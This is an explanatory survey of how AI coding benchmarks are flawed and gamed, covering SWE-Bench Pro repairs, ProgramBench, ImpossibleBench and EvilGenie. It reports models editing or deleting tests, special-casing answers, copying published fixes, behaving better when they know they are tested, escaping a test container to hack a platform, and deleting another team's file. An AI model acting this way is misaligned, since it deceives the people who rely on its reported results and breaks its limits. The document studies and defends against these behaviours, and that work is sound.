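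A model can also pass a broken task by having memorised the original fix. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes about possible memorisation to the SWE-Bench Pro scores in their product announcements. Some agents also looked up the original fix online, which the next section covers. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers cannot tell how many passes on broken tasks came from each source.

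### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table counts each of these 480 tasks once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harness or computing environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests required something the description didn't state | 119 | 22 |
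| Tests checked too little or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Description gave away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total is much higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because it includes many changes to the grading files, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the fail-to-pass list named an entire test file, so a correct patch would be rejected if any unrelated test in that file failed.

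A task from Vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses, shows how small an unstated requirement can be. The description said to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two of the four agent set-ups that Dan and colleagues tried did that and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original fix removed the ".app" ending. Adding one sentence repaired the task.

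Some tests depended on how the original fix was written. Explaining that requirement in the description would have given away the solution, so the team discarded those tasks. For each repaired task they kept, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix wrote a solution from the new description, and it had to pass the hidden tests. A passing solution shows that the description gives a competent person enough information, though another correct solution could still fail.

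Most of the tasks with weak tests were removed because the engineers did not write new tests. One came from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests checked only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier 80.3%, because the models are newer, the descriptions contain more information and the most troublesome tasks have been removed. They do suggest that few obstacles remain in the tasks. But the original fixes are still public, so models may score highly partly because they have memorised them, even with internet access blocked.

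### What an unstated name costs

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of unstated names more directly, using SWE-Milestone, another benchmark built from real projects. In 25 of its 98 milestones, at least one test depends on a name or file path that the description doesn't state and an agent could not infer. Ding compared parts of the projects that contained such a test with similar parts that did not. Across 35 published runs, the parts with an unstated name failed 80.6% of the time, and the others failed 48.4% of the time.

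The parts with hidden names might also have been harder for other reasons. Ding therefore took reference solutions that were known to be correct and withheld one hidden name from each. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases, so the missing name alone was enough to cause a failure.

Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged, as one would expect if hidden names lowered most agents' scores by about the same amount. The tests shifted scores within individual projects, however, and favoured agents that reproduced the original names. This could matter where scores are very close. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would add 33 tasks to some leading agents' totals on SWE-bench Verified and 60 to others', a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten agents on that benchmark are within 3.6 points of each other.

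How often the problem occurs seems to depend on how people built the benchmark. Ding checked four other benchmarks and found hidden names or similar details in at least a third of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but in almost none of the tasks that the builders had screened or written to suit the tests.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an even higher rate in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. Its audit counted tests as too strict only if they rejected an actual alternative fix that had been judged valid. This happened in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and two independent sets of AI auditors agreed on 963 of them. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded. Most attempts consisted of adding the missing requirement to the task description without revealing the solution.

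Tests written specially for a benchmark can still have faults. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, has hand-written tests for each task. The *Veritas* (2026) audit deleted one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's gold patches and found that, in 36 of 106 tasks, an incomplete patch still received full marks. Unless the deleted block was unnecessary, those tests accept unfinished work. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions don't specify some behaviour of the reference solution, although the official tests don't always check that behaviour.

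### ProgramBench

Another way to avoid hidden names is to test only what a program's users can observe. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the program's instructions. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small tools to large, well-known programs such as the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

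Hidden tests run the new program and check its effects, such as the text it prints and the files it creates. If the toy function were a ProgramBench task, the agent could run the original with the input 7 and see 12. A missing `half_down` would not matter, because the tests do not examine the program's code.

A language-model agent wrote the tests by exploring each original program and recording what it did. There are 248,853 in total, with a median of 770 per task. Yang and colleagues added several controls:

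| Risk | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A test uses a feature that the agent couldn't know about | Audit of all 200 tasks | No test used a command or option missing from the documentation |
| A test passes almost any program | Automatic search for weak checks, then a trial with a dummy program | The search cut the share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the team removed the rest |
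| The tests miss much of the program | Measurement of how much of the original code they run, on 100 projects | 79.7% on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests |
| The agent copies the original code | No internet access, and a program that the agent can run but not read | With the internet open, AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for three of four models |
| The agent remembers the original code | A separate run in which the agent had to use a different programming language | Scores fell for two Claude models but rose for three GPT models |

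In May 2026, none of the nine models in the study passed every test for any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

The last control in the table doesn't show how much the models relied on memory. A model that remembers how SQLite works can use that knowledge in any language, so a steady score is weak evidence against memorisation. A lower score isn't clear evidence of memorisation either, since the model may just be worse at the new language. The GPT models may have improved because the rule led them to use a language they handled better.

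The agent being tested can also find it hard to discover what the tests require. In principle, it can learn any tested behaviour by running the original program with the right input. But the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code to look for unusual cases and write inputs that trigger them. The agent being tested has to think of those cases itself. It also has to copy any bugs that the tests record, because the original program's behaviour counts as correct.

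ProgramBench's tests are much less complete for some of the largest programs. They run 46.7% of FFmpeg's code, compared with 59.0% for the project's own behavioural tests, and only 13% of the code in Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code. ProgramBench also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a program could be thousands of times slower than the original and still pass.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a separate set of 50 tasks with further controls. Vetto audited the original benchmark and set out to fix problems including duplicate tests and clues left in the agent's working environment. Duplicate tests don't change whether a program passes everything, but they distort partial scores by counting the same behaviour several times. Vetto accepts that models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but argues that this doesn't mean they can rebuild them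 from memory.

ProgramBench's solution to the naming problem works only for programs that people run directly. Programmers use libraries such as Django and SymPy by calling their functions by name, so a task description that asks for a new library function has to state the function's name.

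## Programs written to pass the tests

GenProg (2009) repairs bugs in C programs by a kind of artificial evolution. It makes many altered copies of a faulty program, runs each one on a set of tests, and breeds the next generation mainly from the copies that pass the most tests. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), written by GenProg's creators, describes its main legacy as the proof that a machine could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

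One experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output stored in text files. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that after several generations many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, so the test function had nothing to compare and gave full marks to that program and all its peers. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, sums up the winning patch as deleting the trusted output and printing nothing.

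The toy example's rounding program passes because nobody tested n = 7, and a memorised copy of the formula program passes because it is correct. GenProg's program passed because it interfered with the test, which papers usually call reward hacking. GenProg has no concept of a test. Its evolutionary search keeps whatever raises the score, and deleting the files did. A language model, unlike GenProg, can read the task and an instruction not to cheat.

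The shortcuts differ in what they exploit:

| What the program or agent exploits | How it gets a pass |
|---|---|
| Visible examples | It recognises the tested inputs and returns their answers (special-casing), like the toy lookup program |
| Expected answers within reach | It reads, changes or deletes the stored answers |
| The comparison step | It makes the check succeed whatever the answer is |
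| A published fix | It copies the developers' own solution from the project's later history |

A copied fix, like a memorised one, is usually a correct program, so the pass verdict is right but the score overstates the model's ability. Unlike memorisation, copying shows up in the record of the agent's commands.

Some of GenProg's other repairs passed because of more ordinary weaknesses in the tests. Tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list. Given five tests for a small web server, it closed a security hole by removing the whole feature that contained it. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair. In another project, two pieces of test software encoded failures differently, so a program that always crashed counted as passing. Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a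 program that always crashes could pass each test.

### Tests that contradict the task

Shortcuts are hard to count on an ordinary benchmark because most passes are genuine solutions. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the task, so that a program that follows the description fails. They used 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected answer. In the toy task, for example, the test might require 7 instead of 6 for the input 5. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so the same input needs two different answers.

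For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any edited test that passed with the original human fix or with no fix at all. Agents could read and edit the tests and got feedback after a failed submission. The team instructed the agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, o3 passed 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. Stronger models generally took more shortcuts, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 took fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier.

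The one-off rate is the less reliable of the two because tests in SWE-bench often require details that the description leaves out, so an agent could take a strange expected value for another unstated requirement. That explanation does not apply to the conflicting version, and GPT-5 still passed more than half of it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also object in *EvilGenie* that many of the passes came from correcting the faulty test, which broke the instructions but is what some users would have wanted.

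Claude Opus 4 sorted the passing runs by method: editing the tests, special-casing them, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or tracking earlier calls so that the same input could give a different answer the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly used special-casing. That makes sense, because one extra entry in a lookup table can supply one wrong answer, whereas giving two contradictory answers to the same input usually takes a more elaborate method.

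### Shortcuts on problems that can be solved

An agent that cheats on an impossible task may still work honestly when an honest solution exists. Gabor and colleagues tested this with 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all of them solvable. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a blank solution file, a script for running the tests, and most of the tests with their answers. It could read, edit or delete any of these files. The team held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

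Three signals could flag a run: the program passed every visible test but failed a held-back one, the test files had changed, or a language model that read the program judged it a shortcut. People then reviewed the flagged runs. These are the results for the 145 problems with sound tests:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
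| Genuine but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Special-casing | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Special-casing was rare. Codex wrote one such program and Claude Code wrote three. A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the problem. One from Claude Code tried every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones, where 0 is often right. Gabor and colleagues count heuristic solutions separately because they may be an honest best effort. Gemini deleted the files only after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, so the deletions were harmless. In the one run where it changed the test script, its program was correct anyway.

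The other nine problems had faulty tests, and on these the rates were far higher. Codex special-cased four of the nine, Claude Code three and Gemini two. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For the input 1, a huge number of pairs within the problem's upper limit are valid, but the harness accepts only 20250126 and 1. Without a checker that accepts any valid answer, a harness can reject correct programs while rewarding special-cased ones.

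Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but GPT-5's four out of nine is far above its rate of about 0% on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems with similar tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an unusual right answer than a wrong one. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench probably matter too, because GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems reached 92% with looser instructions.

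Held-back tests were an imperfect way to detect such programs. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-back one. Seven were shortcuts, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-back ones. At least two of its three special-cased programs covered only some of the visible tests and failed others, so checking only passing programs for shortcuts would have missed them.

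### Rates in newer models

In a 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues added models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no significant trend over time across all developers, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Anthropic's own tests in 2025 had also shown a decline, with its classifier flagging 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, a falling rate on a fixed set of problems is ambiguous, because a stronger model solves more of them without shortcuts but may still take shortcuts on harder problems.

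In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Most of the figures below also appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

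| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios go well beyond code tests. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table is therefore better evidence of how widely current models differ than of how often any of them would special-case a programming benchmark.

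The choice of scenarios matters a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's test, but on HoneyBench, a benchmark still in development, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. On one HoneyBench-style task with an obvious temptation, adding a sentence that called it a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it knows it is in a test, a low measured rate may not carry over to ordinary work. (The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative.)

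Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts on an ordinary benchmark task, which was to make a program faster. The model tuned its program to the evaluation data and did much of the work outside the part that the harness measured.

### Why a few visible tests encourage special-casing

Developers often train code models by reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a harness runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the successful ones. If the model has access to the three toy tests and those same tests determine the reward, the lookup program receives the same reward as the formula program.

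On a hard task, the lookup program may also be much easier to write than a real solution. If 1% of the model's attempts are real solutions, 4% are lookup programs and the rest fail, then four out of five rewarded programs are lookup programs. Training would then strengthen special-casing more than problem-solving. If the reward were based on inputs the model had not seen, only the real solutions would be rewarded. Adding more visible tests makes the lookup table more tedious to write, but a program can avoid this by reading its answers from a file.

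GenProg's web server is a small example of how much the number of tests can matter. In *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of language models by Khalifa and colleagues, a model whose fine-tuning examples included 1% cheating went on to cheat catastrophically in later reinforcement learning, according to the summary in *SpecBench* (2026). This fits the arithmetic above, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally. The study doesn't establish how the effect depends on the number of visible tests.

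Learning to cheat on tests may also lead models to misbehave outside code. InternetUA cites August 2026 research in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

### Fixes copied from a project's history

A real software project comes with a version history, a record of every change its developers have made. Programmers read it because an old change often explains why the code looks the way it does. A benchmark task starts from a past version of the project, so if the benchmark's builders copy the whole history, they also include the later change that solved the problem.

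This happened with SWE-bench. A member of the benchmark's team wrote on Hacker News that they had believed their code removed the later history, found that it did not, and patched it. Another member added that the problem seemed to affect only more recent models, and suggested that reward hacking in training might be the cause.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found the full history, including the original fix, inside the benchmark's containers. Most models did not use it, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. If those runs were typical, copying could have added at most about 12 percentage points to a score, and probably less, because the models would have solved some of those tasks anyway.

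Datacurve has an interest in the matter because it makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Intelligence and Coding Agent indices. The copied fixes and the doubts raised by OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro would both be good reasons for the switch. DeepSWE takes its problems from private code, which makes it harder for an agent to find a published fix.

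The obvious remedy is to remove the project's history from the agent's copy. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does this, restoring the history only when the tests run, and also blocks five GitHub addresses. However, an honest agent then loses the older history too, which a human programmer would have had. Other sites also remain open, and package archives often carry later versions of the same code. The Center warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive and that the official copies of the benchmark may remain unpatched, so two published scores may come from versions with different loopholes.

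### Hiding the tests

In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out that researchers had been judging GenProg's patches with the same tests that guided the repair. This evaluation cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that passes those tests but breaks something else. The standard solution is to hide the final tests, which works well against special-casing. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero.

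Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Some of that loss is probably unfair to the models, because a visible test can supply a detail that the description omits. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting agents read the tests but not change them. This restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main method, but it did not stop special-casing or tricks with the comparison.

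Letting agents submit again after a failure has a similar drawback. It raised the average score on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

GenProg could delete the expected answers because its programs ran where the answers were stored. A safer harness moves only the finished program from the agent's workspace to a fresh environment, runs it there with just the input, and compares its output with the expected answers somewhere else. The harness for CodeContests+ works this way.

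This arrangement blocks several shortcuts. A program cannot read or delete answers that aren't in the environment where it runs. It also cannot return an object that counts as equal to everything if its output is passed to the checker as plain text, or count earlier calls if each input gets a fresh run. None of this stops a program that already contains the visible answers, so isolation must be combined with hidden tests.

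Isolation takes computing time, since every run needs its own environment. It suits contest programs, which already communicate by text. Tests in a software project, however, usually call the project's functions directly, so they have to run together with the model's code, and the harness can do little more than restore the original test files before running them.

ProgramBench avoids that difficulty by testing whole programs from outside. According to Vetto, the agent's container also lacks the tests and the project's history. This approach makes extra work for the agent. The four leading agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions experimenting with the original program.

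A container must also prevent agents from escaping. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Clear instructions

Instructions are easy to add and can greatly affect how often models take shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, all of which forbade changing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 both took shortcuts more than 85% of the time with the two loosest prompts. The strictest prompt told them to stop and report any faulty test, and the rates with it were 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original problems.

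The effect was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents end the run by asking for human help was more effective, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The same prompt wording therefore works on one model and has little effect on another. It may also fail to cover shortcuts that nobody thought to mention. Efroni (2026) set out to test this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them. If one laboratory uses a strict prompt and another a loose one, their rates cannot be compared.

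### Reading the solutions

A language model can read large numbers of solutions and look for shortcuts. On the EvilGenie problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge missed no known shortcut and raised one false alarm. Most of its disputed verdicts came from the problems with faulty tests, where people could also disagree. But the whole evaluation contained only 12 confirmed cases, and contest programs are short. Gabor and colleagues note that judges have done considerably worse on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the aims are less clear.

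False alarms matter because shortcuts are rare. Across all EvilGenie problems, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of the other programs. If 10 programs in 1,000 used a shortcut, a judge with those error rates would catch about eight and wrongly flag about ten. METR measured a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on its more complex tasks. At that rate, a judge that caught the same eight would wrongly flag about 46. Someone has to check the flagged programs by hand, which takes the most effort.

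The reviewer also has to read the code itself. At first peralice thought some of the flags on Fable 5.2 were grading errors, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, but the numbers in the code differed from those in the account. Planted shortcuts like Efroni's don't require this judgement, because the environment records their use automatically, but this method can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted.
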